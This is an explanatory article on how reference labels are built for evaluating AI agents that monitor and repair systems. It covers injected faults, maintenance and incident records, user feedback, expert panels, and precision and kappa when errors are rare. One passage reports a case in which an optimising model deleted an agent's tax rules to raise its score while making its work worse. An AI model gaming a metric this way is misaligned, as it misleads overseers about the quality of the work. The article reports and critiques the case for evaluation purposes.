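# Ground truth for evaluating AI agents in operational work: expert review, rare errors and the limits of deployment benchmarks

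## What an operational agent is scored on, and why rare errors make it hard

An operational agent is an AI system that monitors, diagnoses or repairs a working system, such as a cloud service, a software test pipeline, a computing centre or a piece of industrial equipment. Most recent agents consist of a large language model with tools to search logs, query measurements and, where its owners permit, run commands. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes agents from older monitoring software by how they choose the next step. The older software runs the same analysis on every incident, whereas an agent picks each query based on the last result and can also stop and call a human.

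To judge such an agent, an evaluator has to compare its output with the ground truth, meaning what was actually the case. Nobody has direct access to that, so the evaluator uses a reference label for each case. The label is an answer that somebody recorded, perhaps an engineer in an incident report or an expert who read the logs afterwards. The agent's score measures agreement with those labels. If the labels are wrong or incomplete, so is the score, and the evaluator can't tell from the score alone.

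### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the work with a failure in a payment service. A new release keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while it clears space, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service gets no answer in time and tries again. The retries add traffic, which causes more delay, until the service misses its response-time target and an alert goes off.

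An agent on duty could do several things here. Detection means reporting that something is wrong and when it started. Diagnosis means stating the cause, which is the cache setting in the new release, not the slow checkout that set off the alert. Repair means restoring the service, here by rolling back the release.

An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Restarting a server may bring response times down for a while without removing the fault, so an agent can appear to have fixed a problem whose cause it never found. An agent can also identify the cause but have no permission to change anything. Most agents lack that permission. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise a human, six investigate on their own with read-only access, and two can change the running system.

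The survey divides the work more finely, into six stages with separate metrics for each, and concludes that no single accuracy measure covers them all. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, which covers a very different workplace, the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. For the agents that look after its networks and Linux machines, they recommend recording the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised execution and the verified recovery separately, because a command can run to completion without restoring the service.

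A benchmark can score diagnosis and repair separately. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets up live cloud applications, breaks them in 90 different ways and sends in an agent. The agent first submits a written diagnosis and later signals that it has finished the repair, and a separate check scores each submission. Across the combinations of agent and model tested, which used models from the first half of 2026, diagnosis succeeded in 38.1% to 72.6% of attempts and repair in 40.4% to 78.5%. An earlier benchmark, AIOpsLab, had split each failure into four isolated exercises. Clark and colleagues object that real incident handling is one continuous loop, in which early evidence shapes later actions. The objection seems right, but it applies more to how the test is run than to how the results are reported, since *SREGym* still gives separate scores for diagnosis and repair.

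All 90 of those problems contain a failure, so the results don't measure how often the same agents would raise a false alarm on a healthy system. For an agent that watches a system all day, the false alarm rate may be what affects its owners most.

### Four counts and the rates they give

Suppose an agent monitors an automated process for a month, and the process runs 10,000 times. Each run is a case, and 50 cases contain a real error. The agent flags 100 cases as containing an error, and 40 of those flags are right. "Error" here means whatever the agent was supposed to catch, which is how evaluators use the word. Reliability engineers use it more narrowly, distinguishing the fault, which is the root cause, from the error it produces inside the system and the failure that users see.

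| | Real error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags the case | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Agent does not flag it | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Every basic measure of detection is a ratio of two numbers in this table.

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain a real error: 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%.
- Precision is the share of the agent's flags that are real errors: 40 of 100, or 40%. Medical writers call it positive predictive value.
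- The detection rate is the share of real errors that the agent flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. It also goes by the names of recall and sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of error-free cases that the agent leaves alone: 9,890 of 9,950, or about 99.4%.

Precision and detection rate are easy to confuse because both have the same 40 cases in the numerator. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, a 2026 paper on how people interpret medical tests, opens with an example of this mistake. About 86% of patients with prostate cancer get a positive result on a common screening test, but this does not imply that a positive result almost certainly means cancer.

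When errors are rare, overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the agent gets right, can be higher for a useless agent than for one that catches errors. The agent here gets 9,930 of 10,000 cases right, or 99.3%. An agent that never flags anything would get 99.5%, because it would be right on all 9,950 error-free cases and wrong only on the 50 errors.

An agent scores higher on accuracy than one that flags nothing only if more than half its flags are right, because each correct flag adds one right answer and each false flag takes one away. Accuracy counts a false flag and a missed error equally, but hardly anyone who runs a real system would weigh them that way. An engineer who reads this agent's flags reviews an average of two and a half cases for every error found, compared with 200 when reading cases at random.

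Specificity can mislead in a similar way. An agent with 99.4% specificity sounds as if it almost never raises a false alarm, yet when errors are rare, most of its alarms can be false. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) attributed the problem to this intuitive misreading of specificity. They showed that when error-free cases vastly outnumber the others, the standard plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate (the ROC plot) can give a misleading picture of reliability, and a plot of precision against detection rate is more informative.

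These figures all use the true counts, which a real evaluator would not have. Suppose the evaluator instead has the operating record, meaning the tickets, incident reports and fixes that staff produced as they worked. The record holds only 30 of the 50 errors: 24 of the 40 that the agent flagged and 6 of the 10 that it missed. An evaluator who treated this record as complete would count the other 16 correct flags as false alarms and report a precision of 24%.

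### How precision falls with prevalence

Precision depends on the agent and also on how common errors are where the agent works. Write $\pi$ for prevalence, $D$ for the detection rate and $S$ for specificity. A share $\pi$ of all cases contains an error, and the agent flags a fraction $D$ of them, so correct flags make up $\pi D$ of all cases. The remaining $1-\pi$ are error-free, and the agent wrongly flags a fraction $1-S$ of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

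$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)(1-S)}$$

In the example this gives 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.006), or 40%, as in the table. We can now use the same agent, with the same detection rate and specificity, in places where errors are more or less common.

| Prevalence | Real errors in 10,000 cases | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 30 | 99% |
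| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 54 | 94% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 60 | 12% |

When errors are already rare and become rarer still, the number of false flags barely changes, because nearly every case was already error-free, but the number of correct flags falls towards zero. As a result, an agent that looks close to perfect on a test set split evenly between good and bad cases can be wrong in seven out of eight flags on a system that seldom fails.

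Higher specificity would improve precision, but the level required is hard to verify. To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.5%, with the detection rate still at 80%, the agent could raise only about four false flags in 9,950 error-free cases, a specificity of roughly 99.96%. Measuring a rate so close to 100% takes a very large number of error-free cases, and labels accurate enough that a few mistakes among them do not distort the result.

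Test sets tend to contain a high share of positive cases, which raises a detector's measured precision. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for trouble in agents' activity logs. They found that positive cases made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and calculated that one of their own detectors would have a precision of 7.6% if positives were 2% of cases.

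Precision figures from places with different prevalence are therefore not comparable. Medicine has long treated this as a rule. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a 2020 guide for makers of medical tests, calls such comparisons invalid. In its example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a precision of 82% where half the people have the condition, and 19% where one in twenty does.

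The formula lets an evaluator convert precision from one prevalence to another, assuming that detection rate and specificity stay constant. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 primer, treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that the study design and the population can shift them. For operational agents, these shifts probably matter more than the general stability, because specificity depends on which error-free cases the agent sees. An agent can avoid a false alarm more easily on a quiet night than during a planned migration that makes every graph jump, so a test set full of quiet nights will produce a higher specificity than the agent can maintain in deployment.

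Rare errors also make the detection rate imprecise. In the example, the rate is estimated from only 50 errors, and adding more healthy cases would not make it more precise. Catching 40 of the 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89% for the true rate. A month of such data could therefore distinguish two agents only if their detection rates differed greatly.

### How teams with deployed agents evaluate them

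For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026, first published in December 2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked people who build working agents how they check them. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six with one in a pilot with real users. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and at least three researchers coded the notes independently. They also ran a 47-question survey that drew 306 valid responses, which they narrowed to 86 systems in production or pilot use.

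The agents do work ranging from insurance claims to chemistry, and a few handle operations. One diagnoses incidents for site reliability engineers, who keep online services running. It has read-only access and writes bug reports for the engineers to review.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams work without a benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. They rely on A/B tests (giving different versions to different users), user feedback and monitoring in production. In the survey, 74% of respondents said people check the agent's output, and 52% use a language model as a judge. Only 39% had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative such as existing software or human staff.

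These percentages call for some caution. Survey questions were optional, and the figures on evaluation methods come from 31 systems, so 74% means 23 systems. Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their professional networks and events about agents, and they advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The interviews are also at least a year old, and the models have changed several times since. Still, the sample leans towards well-connected teams with working products, so it is more likely to overstate the care that goes into evaluation than to understate it.

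Having a person check the agent's output is a sensible safeguard, but it fills in only part of the table above. An engineer who accepts or rejects each flag gets the top row, the 40 and the 60, and can work out precision, but never sees the ten errors the agent missed. Some teams that use a language model as a judge partly guard against this kind of blind spot by sending its low-confidence cases to experts and drawing a random sample of its high-confidence cases for review.

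The interviewed teams gave practical reasons why there are so few benchmarks. Much of this work has no public data, and two teams, including the one behind the incident agent, described months of collecting and labelling data. Other teams customise the agent for each client, so no single test set would fit. Coding agents are easier to evaluate because a program either compiles and passes its tests or does not. Most other agents get no such quick signal, and for an insurance agent the only feedback may be a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

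Five teams built their own benchmarks anyway. One started from scratch and had experts label the right answers. The other four used test cases, logs and support tickets they already had.

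## Labels from injected faults, operating records and user reactions

Having experts read every case would give the best first labels, but few teams could afford that for 10,000 cases a month. Most evaluators start with something cheaper. They break a test system on purpose so that they know the cause, reuse existing staff tickets and repair records, or count user reactions to the agent's output. This gives them commands, repair jobs or clicks, from which they still have to infer whether there was an error and what caused it.

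### Injected faults

Fault injection means deliberately breaking a system. An engineer chooses a component and a kind of fault, and a tool applies the fault for a set time while monitoring continues as usual. The agent later receives the monitoring data as evidence. The label comes from the injection command, which specifies the component, the fault and the start and end times.

For *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, Cai, Nie and colleagues built two sets of cases from injected faults and published them in June 2026. AIOps2025 has 400 cases from a demonstration web shop made up of 13 services (small programs that call one another). RCA100 has 103 cases from another demonstration shop, which runs about a dozen services on Alibaba's cloud. The faults include overloaded processors, delayed network traffic, full disks and faulty new releases.

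In one AIOps2025 case, the tool overloaded the processor of the shop's email service for 21 minutes. The label identifies the service and the fault, and lists several wordings an agent may use for the fault and the measurements that should show it, such as processor use and response time. RCA100 labels also contain a causal chain. In one, errors begin in the payment service, spread to checkout and end in failed orders, and the label specifies at least 882 errors at each step.

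Most of this detail is not in the injection command, so Cai and colleagues had to add it. They injected every fault several times before accepting it as a scenario, presumably to rule out effects that appear only once. Detection software then picked out candidate evidence from measurements, logs and records of calls between services. Three site reliability engineers confirmed or revised this evidence without seeing one another's answers, and a senior engineer settled the remaining disagreements. The label should therefore describe what an expert can observe in the data, which may differ from what the command was meant to do.

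Cai and colleagues give three reasons why an injected fault may not make a usable case. One is that the fault may have no visible effect, because services can retry failed calls, switch to a simpler mode or start extra copies of themselves under load. A label taken from the injection command would still record a fault, so an agent that correctly reported a healthy system would lose marks.

A fault can also trigger an alert but leave too little data for even an expert to work out how the fault caused it. The label is true, but nobody could infer it from the evidence, so an agent could only get it right by guessing.

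Finally, an injected fault may not have the intended effect. Cai and colleagues give the example of pressure on a processor that unexpectedly makes the system run out of memory and kill a process. The command would give the label "processor", but the data would show a memory failure, so an agent that read the data correctly would be marked wrong.

Other benchmarks check for some of this. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) covers failures on Kubernetes, software that runs cloud services and restarts them when they fail, so it may hide an injected fault. *Cloud-OpsBench* therefore confirms that the system is healthy, injects the fault, verifies that it took effect, and rejects the case if it still fails the check after three corrections.

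Rejecting bad cases makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Cai and colleagues drew their 503 cases from a much larger pool, whose size they do not give, and kept only those with a complete trace that an expert could follow. This removes impossible questions, but also faint failures, which an agent on duty is probably most likely to miss. Cai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their faults mostly have one cause and occur in controlled settings, whereas failures in production often have several causes at once, come and go, or build up over a long time.

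Cai and colleagues also describe the datasets as validated by competition, because 6,093 teams entered two contests that used them. This shows that many people could run the benchmark. The contests would be better evidence of the labels' accuracy if entrants had reported mistakes and the organisers had corrected them, but Cai and colleagues describe no such process.

An outside check gives some idea of how often published cases have problems. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened 542 cases from eight public fault datasets, including AIOps2025 and RCA100, and 348 (64%) passed. It excluded 69 cases because the period before the fault was not clean, so another disturbance may already have been under way, and another 56 because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault.

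Bi and colleagues do not break these exclusions down by dataset, so most of the failures may be in the other six. Some of the 56 may also be real faults that were too subtle for the model to detect. Still, if one case in ten shows no detectable sign of its labelled fault, an evaluator should check a public dataset's labels before relying on them. Bi and colleagues also had to delete traces of the injection tools from the data, because an agent could have read the answer from them.

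### Having an expert check the injected faults

*DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that repair databases, using faults written by language models. For each sample, a model wrote a complaint that a user might send, a set of queries that the fault should affect, and a script that causes the fault. A program ran the queries before and after the script and dropped the sample if their performance hardly changed. Of 8,836 candidates, 7,394 passed.

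This check catches faults that the database absorbs. It can't tell whether the queries slowed down for the reason given in the label, and for that the team turned to a database administrator with five years of experience. The administrator reviewed 600 samples and asked four things about each:

- Could this situation plausibly arise in a real business?
- Does the fault work by the database's own rules, without tampering with the operating system?
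- Does the script run, and do its settings take effect?
- Does the user's complaint match what actually happened?

The last question catches mistakes that a timing check would miss. Some complaints mentioned a full disk when the script had never filled the storage, or failed logins when the fault only slowed queries. The reviewer also looked for scripts that had timed out, because the automatic check could mistake a timeout for a reproduced fault. The reviewer could approve each sample, discard it or send it back to a language model for revision, and 454 samples ended up in the test set.

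The expert rejected about a quarter of the samples that had passed the automatic check. That share probably doesn't apply to the whole collection, since the team chose these 600 samples because an earlier agent did worst on them. A misleading complaint leads the agent to look for the wrong fault, which is likely to make the sample look hard, so choosing difficult cases tends to collect faulty ones too.

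The other 6,940 samples form the training set, and the administrator never reviewed most of them. Since 6,940 is 7,394 minus 454, the count implies that the training set also includes the 146 samples that did not pass the review. There was only one reviewer, so doubtful cases could not show up as disagreements between experts.

### Operating records

A system's operating record can show which failures it has in normal use, which injected faults can't. A technician or engineer opens a ticket or work order, describes the problem, does the job and closes the entry, sometimes with a code for the type of failure. To turn these entries into labels, an evaluator counts each one as an error, takes its code or description as the cause, and treats every case without an entry as error-free.

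Staff do not write operating records to serve as evaluation labels. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026), a study of 16,316 maintenance records, notes that work orders document interventions rather than failures. An analyst needs other sources, such as alarm logs and sensor data, to establish whether, when and why something failed. For example, a scheduled oil change produces a work order even though nothing has failed, and a fault that disappears after a restart may be a failure that no work order records.

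*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from such records for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, mainly the chillers that cool large buildings and data centres. It includes 53 failure-mode records and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. Unlike a work order, a failure-mode record describes how a part can fail. A worn bearing, for example, may result from poor lubrication and show up as vibration and lower oil pressure. Patel and colleagues present the failure-mode records as a diagnostic "ground truth", but these records hold general engineering knowledge and can't establish that a particular chiller had a worn bearing on a particular day.

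The work orders refer to particular machines and dates, and each carries a standardised failure code. According to the benchmark's inventory, the researchers, not the technicians, created the 137 codes. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) explains how they did so. The original orders had no codes, only descriptions that were often incomplete and full of jargon. A language model drew up a list of codes from an international standard for reliability data, and software then assigned codes to the orders based on their descriptions. For low-confidence matches, the researchers generated further codes. Finally, a language model linked the equipment's alerts to likely codes.

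No engineer checks the assigned codes in any of these steps. A code such as "compressor overhaul" looks like a technician's finding, but it is software's interpretation of a technician's note. The interpretation may usually be right, but an evaluator would need to measure how often before using the codes as reference labels.

The codes affect scores in *AssetOpsBench* indirectly. People wrote an expected answer for each of its 141 tasks, and a language model judges the agent's work against that answer. Some tasks involve the work-order history, such as deciding whether a rise in repairs justifies replacing a machine. Miscoded jobs will distort any expected answer that relies on counts of jobs by type.

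Work orders can also give the wrong time for a fault, because technicians often log them after the fact. Patel and colleagues found that the orders line up poorly with sensor readings and alerts, and they kept the mismatch on purpose because an agent in a real plant has to deal with it. That makes sense for the agent's input, but it can cause scoring errors when the orders are used as labels. Suppose a chiller fails on Monday and the technician logs the job on Thursday. If the agent flags the failure on Monday, an evaluator who doesn't allow for the delay could count a false alarm on Monday and a missed error on Thursday.

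Records elsewhere can be as poor as those in *AssetOpsBench*. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a month of records from a rice-processing plant that list costs and materials but mostly omit symptoms, causes and repairs. They class some bearing and belt replacements as preventive work and comparable jobs as corrective. One elevator had three orders that month, for a bearing, a sprocket and "general maintenance", and nothing in the records connects them. An evaluator could count these as three errors, as one recurring error, or as none if the orders were labelled "preventive".

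Software companies tend to write longer incident reports, but the stated cause may still be unreliable. For *DiagDBench*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues collected incident records from a company's database team. A set of rules had filled in the "root cause" field with a category, and nobody had verified it. The researchers used 1,086 of these records as material for new injected faults, which they could then test. That seems better than using the field as a label.

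*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from cloud providers' public incident reports, notes that the causes given in the reports reflect what engineers chose to document under operational and disclosure constraints. The people who labelled the reports had not run the systems, so they could not supply what the reports left out.

### Errors that never enter the record

Some errors never appear in operating records. An engineer may restart a service without recording the fault, or fix a second fault while repairing the first. A system may recover before anyone looks, and if a result is wrong but plausible, nobody may open a ticket.

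The effect on the scores depends on which errors are missing. In the example of 10,000 runs, the incomplete record lowered measured precision but left the detection rate at its true value of 80%, because the agent had flagged 24 of the 30 recorded errors.

This happened only because the record contained 60% of the errors that the agent flagged and 60% of those that it missed. Real records probably include a larger share of obvious errors than of subtle ones. A crash is hard for either staff or the agent to overlook, while both may miss a slight drift in a measurement. Suppose the 30 entries had instead included 28 errors that the agent flagged and 2 that it missed. Measured detection would be 28 of 30, or 93%. An evaluator who has only the record can't tell these two situations apart.

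### Labels that change during conversion

A bug in the program that converts records into labels can give even a correct record the wrong label. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case involving an agent that reviews contracts. Human reviewers had decided whether each clause broke the rules, marked the relevant words and written down their reasons. The conversion program set the label to "non-violative" whenever it did not find a particular string in the accompanying data, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation.

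In one case, an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses for its jurisdiction, but the bug labeled it "compliant". When the agent correctly flagged the omission, this counted as a false positive. A second model, which rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score, then deleted the tax rules to remove the supposed mistake. This change raised the score but made the agent's work worse.

Wahi does not report how many labels the bug affected. The cases come from contract review, but the same mistake would be easy to make with maintenance records. A programmer might decide that a work order without a failure code means nothing failed. The chiller work orders originally had no codes, so that rule would have labelled them all error-free.

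This kind of bug is also hard to notice when errors are rare. Suppose it changes the labels of 10 of the 50 errors in the example to "no error", and the agent had flagged 8 of those 10. The number of error-free labels rises from 9,950 to 9,960, which is easy to miss in a summary. Measured precision falls from 40% to 32%, and the drop looks like the agent's fault. A safer program would leave the label empty when a field is missing and report how many labels it left empty, so that somebody could read those cases.

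### User reactions

When an agent is in daily use, its users also react to it by accepting or rejecting its proposals, dismissing its warnings or clicking a feedback button. These reactions take almost no effort to collect, and they concern the agent's real work.

Mendral, a company that built an agent to diagnose failed software tests, published its own account of such signals in 2026. Its team has since announced that it is joining Anthropic and winding down the hosted product. The agent worked on continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of a program after each change to its code. When a test run failed, the agent searched the logs and recent changes for the cause. By default, it proposed a fix on its own only if it rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100.

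Alba, in *How We Know If Our Agent Is Right*, reports 36,564 investigations in 60 days, of which 35,305 ran to completion. The company had only users' reactions to judge them by, because it had no set of labelled failures for comparison and couldn't reliably repeat old investigations. By the time of a rerun, somebody had fixed the code or restarted the machine, and nobody had stored the original state.

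| Reaction | Count in 60 days | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team merged the proposed fix | 429 | 628 decided fixes | 68.3% |
| User dismissed an incident as not a real problem | 81 | 9,226 incidents | 0.88% |
| User asked for a reassessment | 94 | 35,305 completed investigations | 0.27% |
| User clicked thumbs up or down | 70 | 35,305 completed investigations | 0.20% |

Alba gives the last share as 0.14%, which doesn't match the counts in the same account. By either figure, users gave explicit feedback on at most about one investigation in 500.

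### Why a rejected fix may rest on a correct diagnosis

The merge rate looks most like an accuracy figure. To see what it measured, the company examined the customer with the worst record, who had merged only one of 14 high-confidence fixes. Staff read three of the rejected fixes in detail and judged all three diagnoses correct.

In one case, 19 test files had failed because the test environment lacked browser features they needed. The agent found that a setting was missing and proposed adding it to an existing configuration file. The team rejected the proposal, then added the same setting in a new file. In another case, the agent had identified a broken import path, but the team preferred to delete the test. The last fix would have automatically kept a dependency file up to date. The team chose not to invest in it, and the same failure kept coming back.

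The evidence for the first diagnosis is strong because the team shipped the same fix. For the other two, readers have to rely on the company's judgement of its own product. Deleting a test, for instance, stops the failure whatever its cause, so it doesn't confirm the diagnosis. Three cases are also too few to show how often a diagnosis is correct despite a rejection, but they show that this happens, so 68.3% can't be read as the agent's accuracy.

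A fix can also be merged without removing the fault. An intermittent test failure may disappear after somebody adds an automatic retry, even though its cause remains. Mendral's system counted such cases as resolved, just like those in which the agent had removed the cause. The 628 fixes are also not typical of the agent's work, because it proposed fixes mainly where it was confident.

The same confusion can affect measured precision. Ranger's *When a Test Fails*, another company's own account, describes an agent that sorts failed tests. The scoring counted every cancelled issue as an agent failure. Staff looked into these supposed false positives and found that many were real issues that the customer didn't care about, such as a wrongly configured test account or an unstable test environment. The agent had only two answers to choose from, and neither fitted these issues.

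### Why dismissals give only a floor

Mendral's users could dismiss an incident as invalid, meaning it wasn't a real problem. Alba regards this as one of the cleanest signals and treats the 0.88% as a minimum for the share of incidents that the agent got wrong. A mistake counts only if somebody reads the report, recognises the mistake and chooses this reason. The 81 therefore exclude mistakes in reports that nobody read or that an engineer closed as duplicates.

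The true share could be far above this floor. In the same account, Alba sorts most of the 9,226 incidents by the agent's stated confidence and by outcome. The rows add up to 3,216 dismissals of every kind, or about 35% of all incidents. Users therefore dismissed roughly 40 incidents for every one they marked as invalid, and Alba suspects that many of the other dismissed incidents were wrong too. Depending on how one interprets a dismissal, the evidence is compatible with an error share of 1% or of more than a third. Some of the incidents that users resolved or left open may also have been wrong.

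These numbers cast doubt on Alba's conclusion that the agent was more often wrong when it was more confident. Alba infers this from users dismissing 42% of incidents at a confidence of 90 but only 21% at 70. However, at most 81 of the 2,594 dismissals at 90 can have been made because the incident was invalid. Users may have dismissed the rest because they were duplicates or because they lacked time, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the agent's confidence was justified.

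Even the floor depends on the users being right. If some of the 81 were real but unimportant, like Ranger's cancelled issues, the true share could be lower still. The number also measures false alarms better than wrong diagnoses, because an incident can be a real problem with the wrong explanation.

Alba describes one such case, in which the agent, with 90% confidence, blamed job failures on an import error that filled the logs. Eight days later, the system automatically investigated again and found the same error exactly 52 times in every job, including those that had passed. The failing jobs had lost contact with the machine that ran them, probably because it had run out of memory.

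In another case, the agent found old names in unfinished code on a side branch and proposed changes as though that code were part of the main program. A team member dismissed the incident as invalid, and the agent worked out what had gone wrong in a later automatic reassessment. The system carried out 8,523 reassessments in the 60 days, far more than users requested. The same agent makes these reassessments and may repeat its own mistakes, so a diagnosis that is unchanged after reassessment still has no independent label.

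## Labels from expert panels and what their disagreement means

A panel of experts can supply the independent label that an agent's reassessment of its own work can't, as long as each expert reads the evidence before learning what the agent or the other experts concluded. Panels are expensive when errors are rare, but they show where experts disagree, which tickets and clicks don't.

### How a panel labels a case

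*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the causes of bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines at once. It contains 120 real bugs from 11 such systems. For each bug, the agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. A panel of three annotators labelled every bug.

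A panel starts with written criteria. In this case, the annotators read the report, the fix and the surrounding code, then marked the smallest part of the old code that contained the bug. They left out tests, tidying and extra safety checks unless these were needed to explain the bug.

These rules settle cases on which two competent programmers could disagree. One bug in ZooKeeper, software that coordinates a group of servers, could leave the servers holding different data after a restart. The bug report is mostly about how the servers elect a leader, but the cause was a shutdown routine that kept old data in memory. A programmer could have hidden the symptom by adding a check at a later step, but under the rules an annotator can't label that step as the cause. Even so, Jiang and colleagues name one function as the cause in their description of the bug, while the label they reproduce lists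 two functions in different files. An agent that found only the shutdown routine would have found the whole cause according to the description, but only half of it according to the label.

For an agent that monitors a running system, the criteria would have to settle other questions, such as whether a fault that disappears after a retry counts as an error. They also need an option for cases that the evidence can't decide. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) propose that reviewers audit transcripts of doctors' appointments against medical guidelines, with an explicit "indeterminate" outcome. Without one, a reviewer who finds no mention of a required step has to guess whether the doctor omitted it.

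The experts then pilot the criteria on cases that won't be in the final set. For *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five pain-medicine professionals each scored 25 practice answers alone and then met to discuss their differences. They concentrated on borderline questions, such as when an incomplete answer becomes a safety concern. If experts disagree in a pilot because a rule is vague, the evaluator can still rewrite it.

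The experts then label the real cases independently, without seeing the agent's output or one another's answers. The two oncologists who checked 80 reference answers for *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) worked this way. An agent's output can sway an expert. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician confirmed one of ten critical flags when reading blind and six after weighing the software's reasoning, although part of that change came from context the clinician had missed on a quick first reading.

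The evaluator measures agreement before any discussion, then has the conflicts adjudicated. Some panels do this by majority vote. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-disease study whose reference label was the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. Other panels send conflicts to a senior expert or talk them through. Discussion lets one expert point out a log entry that another overlooked, but it may also favour whoever argues most confidently.

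Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend choosing the adjudication method in advance and keeping the original ratings. Otherwise, an evaluator could try several methods and report the one that gives the agent the best score. Adjudication can't correct a mistake that all the experts made, because their labels don't conflict.

### Agreement in DistDebug-Bench

Jiang and colleagues kept the annotators' separate sheets for only 51 of the 120 bugs, so the agreement figures cover only those bugs. For the other 69, the annotators settled their differences by discussion and nobody kept the earlier labels.

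| What the annotators marked | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.919 |
| Files | Jaccard similarity | 0.902 |
| Functions | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.866 |
| Functions | Jaccard similarity | 0.837 |
| Blocks, within five lines | Coverage | 0.861 |
| Blocks, within five lines | F1 | 0.848 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of items that both annotators marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. It ignores the many files that neither marked, which would otherwise push agreement close to 100%. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts for chance agreement, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Coverage is the share of one annotator's blocks that another also found, and F1 also penalises extra blocks that only the second annotator marked.

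These figures are high, though the annotators agreed less on exact line numbers than on blocks. A tolerance of five lines is also generous when the median labelled block is only four lines long.

Two features of the procedure made agreement easier. The annotators could see the fix, so they did not have to diagnose the failure from logs. Jiang and colleagues had also chosen bugs whose fixes pointed to a clear cause. For ZooKeeper, they began with 4,789 public reports, which automatic filters cut to 99. They inspected 50 of these by hand and accepted 18. A panel that has to explain ordinary incidents from logs alone would probably agree less.

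Because the sheets are missing, a reader who doubts one of the 69 labels cannot find out whether all three annotators chose it or one persuaded the other two. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, avoided this problem by releasing its physicians' reasons and the intermediate versions from every stage.

Even complete records of agreement can't show that the labels are right. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* acknowledges this limit. One researcher wrote the study's criteria and answers, and a second rater applied them. Their agreement therefore measures how consistently people can apply the criteria, and a mistake in the criteria wouldn't affect that measure.

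### Why kappa looks odd when errors are rare

Suppose two experts read the same 1,000 cases. Each marks 10 as errors, but they have only five of those in common.

| | Expert B marks an error | Expert B marks none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A marks an error | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Expert A marks none | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 990 cases, so raw agreement is 99%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each marked ten cases at random would agree almost as often, because most cases would go unmarked by both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

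$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Both experts would mark a case by chance with probability 0.01 × 0.01, and both would leave it alone by chance with probability 0.99 × 0.99, so their expected chance agreement is 0.9802. Kappa is then (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49, which many researchers would call moderate agreement.

If errors were common, the same number of disagreements would give a much higher kappa. Suppose each expert marks 500 of the 1,000 cases as errors, and 495 of those cases are the same. They still disagree on 10 cases and raw agreement is still 99%, but chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.98. An evaluator therefore can't use kappa to compare panels that reviewed sets of cases with different error prevalence.

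The low kappa in the first case is still informative. Agreement on positives is a more direct measure. It is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks the two experts made, which here is 10 / 20, or 50%. When errors are rare, kappa is close to this number. The experts disagree about half of what each of them calls an error, which matters to anyone planning to use these labels.

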